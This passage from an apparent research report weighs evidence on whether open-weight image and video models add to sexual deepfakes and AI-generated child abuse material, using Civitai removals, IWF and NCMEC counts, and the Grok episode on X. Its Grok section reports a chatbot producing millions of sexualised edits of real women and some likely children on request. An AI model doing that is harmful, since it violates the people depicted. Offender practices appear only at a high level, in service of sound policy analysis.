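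A tenth of the models could also represent far more than a tenth of past use. Archivists had reason to save popular models first, and the 100 most popular accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads before the ban. But the copies were harder to find than the originals. Searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not turn up a file called "LORA", so users had to know about the separate search page. This may have put off casual users, but committed ones would have needed only a link to the page.

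Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published the same month, found that a few accounts had posted most of the re-uploads it examined. Hugging Face removed some of the files after Transformer sent it the links, but left those accounts open. Removal is easier in principle when a few accounts post most of the files, but archivists also keep duplicates. Wang and colleagues found two Hugging Face repositories holding the same 9,982 files, so deleting one would have left every file available in the other.

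Wang and colleagues found that 997 of the 8,318 models they identified on the archive site, or 12 per cent, were no longer on Civitai by May 2026. This is the share of archived models that Civitai had removed, so it does not confirm the 10 to 15 per cent estimated from 404 Media's figure, which is the share of removed models that someone had re-uploaded. If the archive had also copied another 8,000 models that Civitai still hosted, the 12 per cent would fall to about 6, even though the same number of banned models survived. In addition, most of the 8,318 were general sexual models, not models of real people.

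### Comparing two changes

Counting surviving models can't establish whether abuse fell. One way to estimate that is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a series that the ban affected with the change over the same period in a series that it did not:

effect of the ban = (after − before in the affected series) − (after − before in the comparison series)

To estimate the ban's effect, researchers could divide public figures into those who had models on Civitai before the ban and those who had none. They could then count new sexual deepfakes of each group on the same forums, over equal periods before and after the ban.

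| New deepfakes per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with models on Civitai | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| People without | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The ban's estimated effect is −30 − 10 = −40 deepfakes a week. This assumes that without a ban, the first group would have risen by 10, as the second group did, from 200 to 210. The actual figure was 170, which is 40 lower. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given a reduction of 30.

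This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same number without the ban. If they would have changed by the same percentage, the first group would have reached 220 and the estimate becomes −50. Researchers can check which assumption fits better by plotting both series for many months before the ban. They can also repeat the calculation with a false earlier ban date, such as January 2025. A large "effect" at that date would mean that the two groups were already diverging.

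The estimate also assumes that the ban didn't affect the comparison group, but it may have. A user who can't find a model of one actress might use a different method to make images of another person. If this explains all 10 additional deepfakes in the second group, the ban reduced the total by only 20, half the estimate. The formula counts those 10 twice, once as part of the first group's decline and again as growth that the ban supposedly prevented in that group.

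People without a Civitai model are also likely to be less famous. A closer comparison might be between people whose deleted Civitai models reappeared on Hugging Face and people whose deleted models did not. The spreadsheet behind 404 Media's count could supply both lists. If access to models affects the number of deepfakes, deepfakes of people whose models did not reappear should fall further. Researchers would still have to match the two groups on earlier downloads, because archivists probably favoured popular subjects.

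The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of groups. New forum posts are plentiful and carry dates, but users repost old images, so a program would have to filter out duplicates. Takedown requests to websites or search engines measure the harm more directly, though one victim may file hundreds. Victims' reports to hotlines and the police are more direct still, but they can arrive months after someone made the image. If a hotline records reports of AI-made and ordinary intimate images separately, the reports of ordinary images could serve as a comparison series, because a publicity campaign that encourages reporting should raise both.

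### Why May 2025 is a hard month to study

Several other events within weeks of the ban could have changed the amount of abuse or the amount reported. The largest was the closure of MrDeepfakes, the leading deepfake site, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act.

| Date in 2025 | Event | How it could distort an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 May | MrDeepfakes closes | Its users move to other forums and raise the counts there |
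| 19 May | Take It Down Act becomes law | Some people stop posting for fear of prosecution, while more victims report |
| 22 May | Civitai loses card payments | Users generate fewer images of every kind on the site |
| July | A rival hub restricts celebrity and pornographic models | Models become scarcer elsewhere too |

The July restriction also followed pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). The rival hub suspended a feature for importing models from Civitai as well, and 404 Media quotes it as partly blaming the controversy over Civitai's real-person content. Other hubs are therefore a poor comparison series, since the ban and the pressure behind it affected them too.

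Suppose the ban cut deepfakes of people who had Civitai models made of them by 40 a week, while former MrDeepfakes users added 60. The count would rise by 20, and a before-and-after comparison would make the ban appear to have increased abuse. Difference-in-differences corrects this if the newcomers also add 60 to the comparison group. If they prefer famous women and add only 20 to that group, the estimate is 20 − 20 = 0, which misses the real reduction of 40 a week.

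Daily counts might separate the effect of the ban from that of MrDeepfakes closing, which happened 17 days before Civitai announced the ban. The Act was signed only three days before the announcement, too close for timing to help, especially since the ban took effect over a period of days and users had been saving copies for a month. The best chance of separating the effects of the Act and the ban is to compare the people they affected, since the Act protects anyone in the United States whose intimate images someone publishes, while the ban affected only people depicted by models on the site.

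The Act also complicates longer studies. It immediately made publishing such images a crime but gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. A rise in takedown requests after that date would partly reflect the new procedure.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's forum counts run until September 2025, so the rise in deepfake posts they measured after the House vote includes any effect of the ban. Any reduction from the ban was evidently too small to offset the other causes of that rise. It could still have been substantial, and someone could reanalyse the series to look for a second change in late May. But many of the requests the two researchers read were for images of private individuals, who were mostly absent from Civitai's catalogue, so these forums may be the wrong place to look for a large effect.

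Cui and colleagues' forum data come from early 2026, more than half a year after the ban, when members were still sharing fine-tuned models with one another. The data cannot show whether the ban had slowed this sharing, because there is no earlier count from the same forum.

### What Civitai's moderation figures count

Civitai knows which models it removed, but its November 2025 review of its moderation does not give the number deleted under the ban. The review mentions new tools for detecting celebrities and other real people. Civitai has published figures for a different category, models that can produce child sexual abuse material. In 2024 it joined voluntary commitments organised by Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and Thorn (2025) publishes the figures that member companies supply, without verifying them.

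In October 2024 Civitai reported that it had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and was removing about 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures as a sign that takedowns can work when a platform enforces them. The figures show that Civitai was enforcing a rule, but we would also need to know how many such models got through to tell whether enforcement worked.

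The 400 are attempts, so one person who tries to upload the same file 20 times may account for 20 of them. Civitai keeps hashes of removed models and automatically blocks exact copies, but a small change to a file gives it a new hash. An uploader who makes such a change may succeed, in which case the figures don't include them.

The number of removals depends heavily on how hard Civitai looked. At 5 to 10 a month, Civitai would remove 60 to 120 models a year. But it had reported 183 retroactive removals by January 2025, and Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, report 282 takedowns between April 2024 and April 2025, including 15 models that Civitai modified and put back. The wording also changed from models "optimized for" abuse material to models "capable of producing" it, which is a much wider category. The higher total could therefore reflect more searching or a looser definition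 as easily as more abuse.

Civitai did not test new models for this capability before hosting them. It scanned their names, tags and example pictures for signs of minors, and otherwise relied largely on user reports, which had to include evidence that the model had produced the offending image. Users submitted 13,156 reports about models in the same period, compared with 282 takedowns. Many reports may have concerned the same models, so the difference does not mean that 98 per cent of reports were wrong.

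Civitai also reported flagging 338,292 prompts as attempts to generate sexual material involving children. That figure includes only prompts entered into Civitai's own image generator, where the company could read them, and omits prompts given to models that people downloaded and ran themselves.

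## Child abuse imagery and the open video models of 2025

Some of what people make with models on private computers later appears on websites and forums, where hotlines search for it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and works to have it removed, publishes detailed counts of the AI-generated material it finds. In 2025 it found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 in 2024. Developers released several capable open video models over roughly the same period, which makes these models a plausible cause of the rise.

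### What the IWF counts

The IWF gets material mainly from public reports and from its analysts' own searches, which few other hotlines have permission to conduct, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Analysts assess each image and video, and the main count covers those realistic enough for British law to treat them as photographs. Cartoons and other plainly artificial pictures go into a separate category, which had 82 AI-generated items in 2025.

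The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 realistic items for 2024 and 2025. Of these, 8,029 were from 2025, which leaves 7,007 for 2024. Subtracting the videos from each year's total gives the number of still images.

| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
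| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Items per report | 36 | 16 |

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) leads with a 14 per cent rise in AI-generated items. But the number of still images fell by about a third, and the average report contained fewer than half as many items as in the year before.

The 14 per cent rise also depends on counting a video as equal to a picture. A clip of a few seconds is one item, and so is a 30-minute film that IWF analysts found on one forum. If each video counted as ten images, the total would have risen by almost 450 per cent. The IWF found more material in 2025 as long as a video counts for more than about 0.7 of an image, and few people would put it that low.

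### More searching or more abuse

The IWF acknowledges that its video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, so some of the rise could be due to more searching.

General growth in the IWF's work explains little of the rise. Confirmed reports of all kinds grew by 7 per cent, from 291,730 to 312,030, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), while reports of realistic AI material grew by 154 per cent. A shift of attention towards AI could explain more. The 491 AI reports were only 0.16 per cent of the total, so moving a few analysts onto AI forums could more than double the number.

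The change in the ratio of images to videos is harder to explain by greater search effort. Analysts found about 540 AI-generated images for every AI-generated video in 2024, and 1.3 in 2025. Searching the same places for twice as long should raise both counts and leave the ratio roughly unchanged. For search effort alone to produce this change, analysts would have had to move from places with almost no video to places full of it that already existed in 2024. Some shift of this kind is likely, since the IWF first received reports of AI-generated CSAM on chatbot sites in June 2025, but it is unlikely to account for most of a 400-fold change.

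The timing also points to a real change. The Japan Times reported the IWF's figures for the first half of 2025, and subtracting them from the annual totals gives those for the second half. This assumes that "webpages" in the half-year figures means the same as "reports" in the annual ones.

| Half-year | Pages with AI material | AI-generated videos | Videos per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 42 | 2 | 0.05 |
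| July–December 2024 | 151 | 11 | 0.07 |
| January–June 2025 | 210 | 1,286 | 6.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 281 | 2,157 | 7.7 |

The number of pages more than tripled in the second half of 2024, when there were still hardly any videos, so the video models of 2025 did not cause that increase. The number of videos per page then jumped in the first half of 2025. The technical reports for two of the main open video models, Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Alibaba's Wan, date from December 2024 and March 2025, so the timing is consistent with these models having contributed to the jump.

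Open weights alone had not led to large numbers of abuse videos, however. Stable Video Diffusion had been available since late 2023, but the IWF found only 13 AI-generated videos in 2024. Analysts recall the first fully synthetic video they saw as a series of jerky images. The newer open models were much better, but so were closed ones such as Google's Veo, and half-yearly totals are too coarse to separate their effects.

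The best evidence of open models' role comes from what analysts saw offenders using and discussing. The IWF describes the open video models released in 2025 as "instantly becoming popular with bad actors". Most earlier videos put a victim's face onto an actor in existing pornography, but analysts now saw scenes generated from a written description or a picture. Together with the timing and the change in the ratio, these observations make it very likely that open video models caused much of the rise in videos. They don't establish how much additional abuse the models caused.

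### Did videos replace images?

Offenders may have made videos in place of images. The IWF doesn't record this, but says its analysts have seen it happen.

The fall in images gives a rough idea of how many of the extra videos may have replaced images. Analysts found 2,408 fewer images and 3,430 more videos in 2025. If one video replaced each missing image, substitution accounts for 70 per cent of the increase in videos, and the other 1,022 videos are additional material. But a video may take longer to make than an image. If offenders make five fewer images for each video, substitution accounts for only 482 videos, and the other 2,948 are additional.

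Both estimates assume that the number of images would have stayed at its 2024 level without the new video models. If it would have reached 10,000 instead, the models led to 5,414 fewer images and only 3,430 more videos, so the IWF would have found more items in total without them. Some of the videos would still be worse than the images they replaced.

The fall in images may have had nothing to do with video. Analysts label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, and AI-generated images have become harder to tell from photographs. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts AI-generated images at 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025. If one in 185 of the others were AI-generated images mistaken for photographs, that would account for the 2,408 "missing" images. Special projects can also affect the totals. In 2024, for example,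 analysts surveyed the AI images on one dark web forum, and a single large forum could supply thousands of images in one year and none in the next.

Figures for 2026 make a lasting switch to video less likely. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of the year, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported. The comparison is between six months and twelve, so the monthly rate had in fact risen to 2.75 times the 2025 average. It was also 80 per cent above the 2024 average. (Pandey gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the IWF's published 4,586, but this hardly affects the result.)

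The number of images fell by a third and then nearly tripled. If offenders had simply abandoned images for video, it should have stayed low. Better image tools may have brought them back, new offenders may have joined them, or analysts may have come across a large collection. The half-year count covers only still images, so it doesn't show whether the number of videos kept rising. The image count is too unstable for anyone to read much into one year's change.

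The severity of the videos also varied. In 2025, 65 per cent of AI-generated videos fell into Category A, the most serious in British sentencing guidelines, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. The IWF takes this as evidence that offenders use AI to make more violent material. But Category A's share of AI-generated videos fell from 78 per cent in the first half of the year to 57 per cent in the second (calculated by subtraction). AI-generated videos were more severe than others in both halves, so the IWF may well be right. Still, the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on which makers or sites analysts happened to find.

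Analysts could reduce these problems by searching a fixed set of forums for the same number of hours each month and counting new items by account. If accounts that started posting videos then posted fewer images, that would be evidence that videos were replacing images. New accounts posting videos would suggest growth, though some could belong to old users under new names.

### The models offenders share

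Offenders also exchange fine-tuned models. IWF analysts found 202 on one dark web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors or other children in the public eye, while others specialised in particular types of abuse. British law now bans models of this kind. *Harm without limits* also reports that some threads about sharing models had tens of thousands of views, though one person can view a thread many times.

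The 202 models are direct evidence that a fine-tuning community serves this abuse. They don't show its size or growth, because there is no earlier count from the same forum and no record of how many people used each file. A few makers may account for much of the supply. In 2024 the IWF reported that one offender had shared links to models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe this person is still active.

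The number of fine-tuned models could fall while abuse grows. Analysts report that some newer base models can produce a convincing likeness from one picture without further training. As this ability spreads, more of the added harm will come from the developer's original release and less from the fine-tuning community.

The IWF calls open models "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM", because they run on a person's own machine without moderation. On the dark web forums its analysts monitor, offenders warn one another that cloud providers could identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use a cloud service. Without open video models, few of these offenders would be likely to switch to a closed service, and they would probably keep using older open models or go without AI-generated video.

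But people who use dark web forums choose them for anonymity, so others may not share their preferences. A teenager who uses a phone app to "undress" a classmate has no reason to join such a forum. The IWF also found that advertisements on mainstream social media led members of the public to AI companion sites that generated criminal images. A visitor to one of these sites wouldn't know whether it ran on an open or a closed model.

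File metadata could provide better evidence. The IWF notes that an image or video file sometimes records which model and add-ons produced it. A monthly tally of these records would at least give a raw count of files attributed to open models, though it would over-represent careless makers because others remove the metadata.

### Developers' release choices

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, the December 2025 paper that compared ten families of open video models, also examined how developers release them. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers foreseeably contribute to harm when they publish a capable video model without filtering its training data or adding lasting safeguards. Their main evidence comes from comparing two generations of an image model.

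Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on web data that included pornography. It filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult models based on Stable Diffusion 1 and 186 based on Stable Diffusion 2, a ratio of 199 to 1.

Most of that gap reflects the second generation's general unpopularity. There were 0.49 adult models for every other model in the first generation and 0.20 in the second, so adult models were about two and a half times as common in the first generation, relative to other models. These figures imply about 75,700 non-adult models for the first generation and 930 for the second, a ratio of 81 to 1. The filter may also have caused some of the unpopularity, since users complained that the second generation was poor at celebrities and artists as well as nudity.

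The filtered model evidently added little to the supply of sexual models. Filtering may not have reduced that supply, though, because anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using the first generation. A filter should do more good when no capable unfiltered model is already in circulation, but by late 2025 people were already using Wan widely for sexual video.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful after one unsafe model has been released. They cite research on piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Extra effort probably deters casual users, including many of the teenagers who make sexual images of classmates. The analogy is weaker for committed offenders on a dark web forum, who have no legal alternative.

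The paper has less evidence on the video models themselves. Kamachee and colleagues read the ten developers' technical reports and found that four mentioned curating the training data, one mentioned protections added through further training, one mentioned evaluations for sexual content, and none mentioned releasing the model in stages. Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data, yet Wan had the most disproportionately sexual following of the ten on Reddit. The other three models with curated data had very little presence in Reddit's sexual forums. That could mean that filtering often works, or that those three models were less useful for realistic video of people, but ten models are too few to tell.

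Kamachee and colleagues say they could not directly analyse how safeguards relate to harm because developers disclose so little. They contacted all ten developers and received one brief reply. Because searching for abusive material would have raised legal and ethical problems, they measured adult sexual content instead and assumed that a model's popularity for making it indicates its use for abuse. For child abuse videos specifically, they cite the IWF's count, which rose from 13 to more than 3,400, so their paper can't independently confirm what caused that rise. It makes a good case that developers could have foreseen the misuse, which is enough for some arguments about responsibility, but it doesn't estimate how much abuse a more careful release would have prevented.

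### The CyberTipline's 1.5 million reports

The largest numbers come from the United States. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American technology companies must report any suspected CSAM they find on their services. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It breaks down the 2025 figure as follows, with numbers rounded.

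| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services | 1.1 million |
| Other CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Users attempting to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000 |
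| Some link to AI, but unclear what | 133,000 |

Amazon's reports, nearly three-quarters of the total, came from scanning data for training AI models, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it was looking for known abuse material in data that included the public web, and was not aware of its models ever having generated any abuse material. These reports therefore mostly concern old photographs and videos, and are some evidence of what is on the web but very little evidence of what people make with AI.

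The reporting form caused part of the confusion. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, companies ticked the same AI box whether they had found known material in training data or a user had generated something new. In the first half of 2025, nearly 80 per cent of the reports with that box ticked involved no AI-generated CSAM, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The New York Times had presented the half-year total of 485,000 reports as a surge in AI-generated material, and its correction did not mention training data.

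Excluding Amazon, there were about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, six times the total for 2024. The two totals may not be comparable, since NCMEC breaks down only the 2025 figure and some of the 2024 reports may also have concerned training data. About 182,000 of the 400,000 reports involved users who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. Services presumably blocked some of these attempts. The 7,000 reports that clearly concern generating or possessing such material are less than half a per cent of the 2025 total including Amazon.

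NCMEC's staff also label files themselves, which is closer to what the IWF does. They classed more than 158,000 of the images and videos submitted between January 2023 and December 2025 as AI-generated, whereas the companies that submitted them had flagged only about 11,000. Company labels are therefore a poor basis for any trend, because a company could multiply its count just by starting to label its files properly.

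The two organisations also get their data in different ways. The CyberTipline mostly receives what companies detect on their own services, so it is more likely to record attempts on hosted AI tools than images made privately with an open model. The IWF finds material after someone has posted it, whichever kind of model produced it. Comparing the two totals would not show whether open or closed models cause more abuse.

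Children's own reports depend less on where analysts search. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The monthly rate roughly doubled. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and more children may have reported images because more of them knew about the service. Still, these reports are some of the better evidence that more children are being harmed, because each one comes from a child who has found such an image. The child will rarely know which model, if any, produced it.

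## Grok's sexualised images as a test of the closed alternative

Many people use closed services, though offenders on the dark web may avoid them. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X had Grok, a closed model, produce far more sexualised pictures than researchers had counted on any deepfake site. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. According to Lawfare, experts had expected such images to come mainly from open models and to circulate in private chats. On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask it to show her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear publicly below her post.

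These requests increased during December 2025. On the 31st, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. X limited the account's image tool to paying subscribers on 8 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on the 12th, according to a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On the 14th, X said it had taken technical measures to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Euronews (2026). Neither of X's restrictions covered Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

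### Estimates from the surge

The European non-profit AI Forensics published the first large sample. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok's account had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to classify what each image showed, and a manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. In 53 per cent of the images, someone wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 per cent of those images showed women. Bouchaud did not claim that the sample was complete and gave no total for X. Most of the sampling period came before Musk's post.

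The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, did estimate a total. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and, with help from AI software, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. It then applied that share to all the images Grok had posted in the period, a total that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as 4.6 million:

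12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

Each sampled picture therefore represents about 231 pictures on X. Chance adds an error of only about 30,000 images either way, but the error is proportionally larger for rare categories. The 101 sexualised images of likely children in the sample scale up to about 23,000 on X, though chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. These ranges don't account for mistakes by the software or an error in the 4.6 million figure.

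Conger and colleagues at the New York Times analysed 525,000 Grok images from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days.

The two totals differ by 1.2 million, although both are based on nearly the same number of images. Part of the gap exists because the newspaper counted only women. If women appeared in 81 per cent of CCDH's sexualised images, as they did in Bouchaud's, counting only women would lower CCDH's share from 65 per cent to about 53 per cent, halfway to the newspaper's 41 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a sexualised image. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the newspaper called its estimate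 conservative. Bouchaud's figures imply that 43 per cent of images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the newspaper's result.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to TechSpot. Indicator mistakenly gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day. Sherwood News reports that Oh classed 85 per cent of Grok's images as sexualised, a higher share than anyone else found. If both figures come from the same count, Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour. The nine-day average was about 20,000 an hour, so Oh's collection probably missed many images.

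None of these classifications established whether a picture showed a real person, or whether that person had agreed to it. Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post, but that figure includes ordinary questions to the chatbot.

### After the restrictions

AI Forensics reported that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to less than 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. Verified accounts had made 22 per cent of all images before X limited the tool to subscribers, and made virtually all of them afterwards. If these accounts kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the number showing minimal clothing fell by about 96 per cent. The limit may have done little for some victims, though. One woman told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

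Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured what remained in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. X had refused them research access, so they used their own ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041. The open model Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. One researcher checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the image, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94 per cent.

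The true share could be somewhat higher, because the researcher checked only flagged conversations and there were 18 times as many unflagged ones. If one in every hundred unflagged conversations was a missed case, the share would rise to 4 per cent. Fontana and colleagues think misses were rare, because the model found about 98 per cent of the positive cases in a test. But only 100 conversations in that test were unflagged, too few to rule out one or two missed cases per hundred.

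| Measurement | Images from | What counted | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in revealing clothing or a sexual pose, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Intimate imagery of a real person, made on request | 3% | None given |

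The last row of the table doesn't count the same set of images as the first three, so the table doesn't show a fall from 65 per cent to 3. For example, a picture of an invented woman on a beach could count in the first three rows but not in the last. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the problem grew or shrank. They also lack a count of all Grok's images, so they can't calculate a total from their share.

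Their sample does suggest that people were making fewer images of any kind. Only 2.5 per cent of the conversations included an image from Grok, whereas in late December at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok had asked for one.

### The baseline for open models

Until 8 January, anyone with an X account could use Grok for free to make a sexualised image of a colleague. Grok ran on xAI's computers, so users did not need to download a model, find an add-on file or own a powerful computer. Cui and colleagues put the graphics memory needed to run a popular open image model at 8 gigabytes. They put it at 24 gigabytes for the video model Wan, which is more than many home computers have.

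This lowers the marginal effect of open weights for that week. Without open image models, many of the people using them for simple edits could have got a similar picture from Grok. After the 14th, fewer could have, so the marginal effect of the same open models would have risen even if nobody had changed or downloaded any files. An estimate of what open weights add therefore needs a date and a description of what closed services allowed at the time.

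Closed services also differ from one another. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* notes that misuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image tool has been far less visible than misuse of Grok, and takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards work. That may be right, but people use those tools in private chats, so abuse there would be less visible anyway. WIRED found that people had used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women in bikinis. How easily abusers could replace open models with closed services depends less on the average closed service than on the most permissive one they can easily reach.

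Even at its most permissive, Grok on X was an incomplete substitute for open models. Most of the images in these counts seem to have shown underwear, swimwear or suggestive poses, while people often use open models for full nudity and sexual acts. Grok on X also published every picture, which gave abusers who wanted secrecy a reason to avoid it. Grok's own website was a closer substitute, with output that AI Forensics describes as vastly more explicit than what the Grok account posted on X.

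Grok's numbers are little help in estimating how much abuse people commit with open models. Oh counted 79 new images an hour on the other leading sites combined. At that rate, those sites would need more than four years to publish 3 million. But Grok's account posted every image it made, whereas people could be making many times more images privately with open models than appear on the sites.

### How quickly access can end

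Defenders of closed models can reply that X cut off most of this activity within two weeks of Musk's post. Nobody can cut off the use of downloaded weights, so comparing open and closed models during the surge understates the harm an open release adds over its lifetime.

Suppose people make 100 abusive pictures a week with open models. While a closed service allows the same edits, they would have made 80 of these anyway, so the open models add 20. Once the service blocks the edits, they could have made only 10 some other way, so the open models add 90. If the service allows the edits for two weeks of the year and blocks them for the other 50, the open models add 4,540 pictures over the year. Extrapolating from those two weeks alone would give 1,040.

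Copies of open models can remain available after the originals are deleted, as happened with Civitai's ban. Cui and colleagues found forum members sharing archived sexual models. The original hosts had deleted 63 per cent of these at least once, but users could still download them from the archives. A closed provider can also act against individual users. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and X could quickly suspend all nine.

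But the reply only works if the owner is willing to act. X restricted Grok's account only after several governments had opened investigations, and AI Forensics found that on 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. Months later, WIRED was still finding sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, though researchers told WIRED that new filters seemed to have reduced undressing. The owner could also loosen the rules again, and blocking new requests doesn't remove pictures that users have already saved or reposted.

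The advantage of closed access is that someone can end it, which helps a lot if they act quickly. But Grok's account produced between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images before the main restrictions took effect.

### Apps that run on open models

An abuser who can't use Grok has other options besides running an open model at home. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind this abuse. The closest match to Grok is a nudify app, which takes an ordinary photograph and returns a version without clothes. Some cost as little as six cents a picture. The paper cites a count of 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads combined, though many users may have downloaded them for other purposes.

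Most of this kind of abuse used face-swap tools from about 2017 to 2022, and the early ones took considerable skill. People can also edit photographs by hand, without a generative model, but probably few of Grok's users would have done so.

Some of these might not have been available to abusers without open models. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many deepfake applications are "wrappers" around open-source research code, meaning websites or apps that pass the user's photograph to a model someone else built and return the result. A nudify app that runs on Stable Diffusion would not exist without open weights, at least not in the same form, so counting it as an independent alternative makes substitution look larger and the effect of open models smaller.

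How much this matters is unknown, because nudify apps generally don't disclose which model they use. Ding and colleagues know of no study that links the apps to their underlying models. Open code also differs from open weights, because a company can use published code to train its own model. Without suitable weights to download, some app makers might have done that or paid for access to a closed model.

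Apps running on older open weights belong in the baseline when assessing a single new model, because they would exist anyway, but not when assessing open weights as a whole. Apps also weaken the claim that access to open models is irreversible, because most of their users never hold the weights. Of 85 nudify sites in an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and those companies could cut them off. The weights would remain in circulation, but a casual user would have to find another app.

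### Whether Grok's users switched tools

If open tools are a close substitute for Grok, their use should have risen when X restricted Grok. No published study appears to have tested this. Cui and colleagues collected their forum data just after the restrictions, between 27 January and 8 March 2026, and a detector attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open model. The study has no earlier data, so it cannot show whether the use of open models had risen.

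Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had studied the same request board up to September 2025, which allows a crude comparison. Their totals average about 10,300 posts and 880 threads a week, compared with about 13,700 posts and 625 threads in Cui and colleagues' data. This is not evidence of switching in either direction, because posts rose by a third while threads fell by nearly as much, the two teams may have captured different shares of the board, and neither total is limited to AI requests.

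Many of Grok's users may have been unlikely to switch to open models. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied an anonymous forum and six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. Forum members shared 156 LoRA files of female celebrities, while Reddit users posted links to 54 commercial nudify apps. The forum's most discussed model for making nude images was mentioned about 16 times as often per post on the forum as on Reddit. People who were used to typing a request on X probably had more in common with the Reddit users, and an app would have been easier for them to switch to than an open model.

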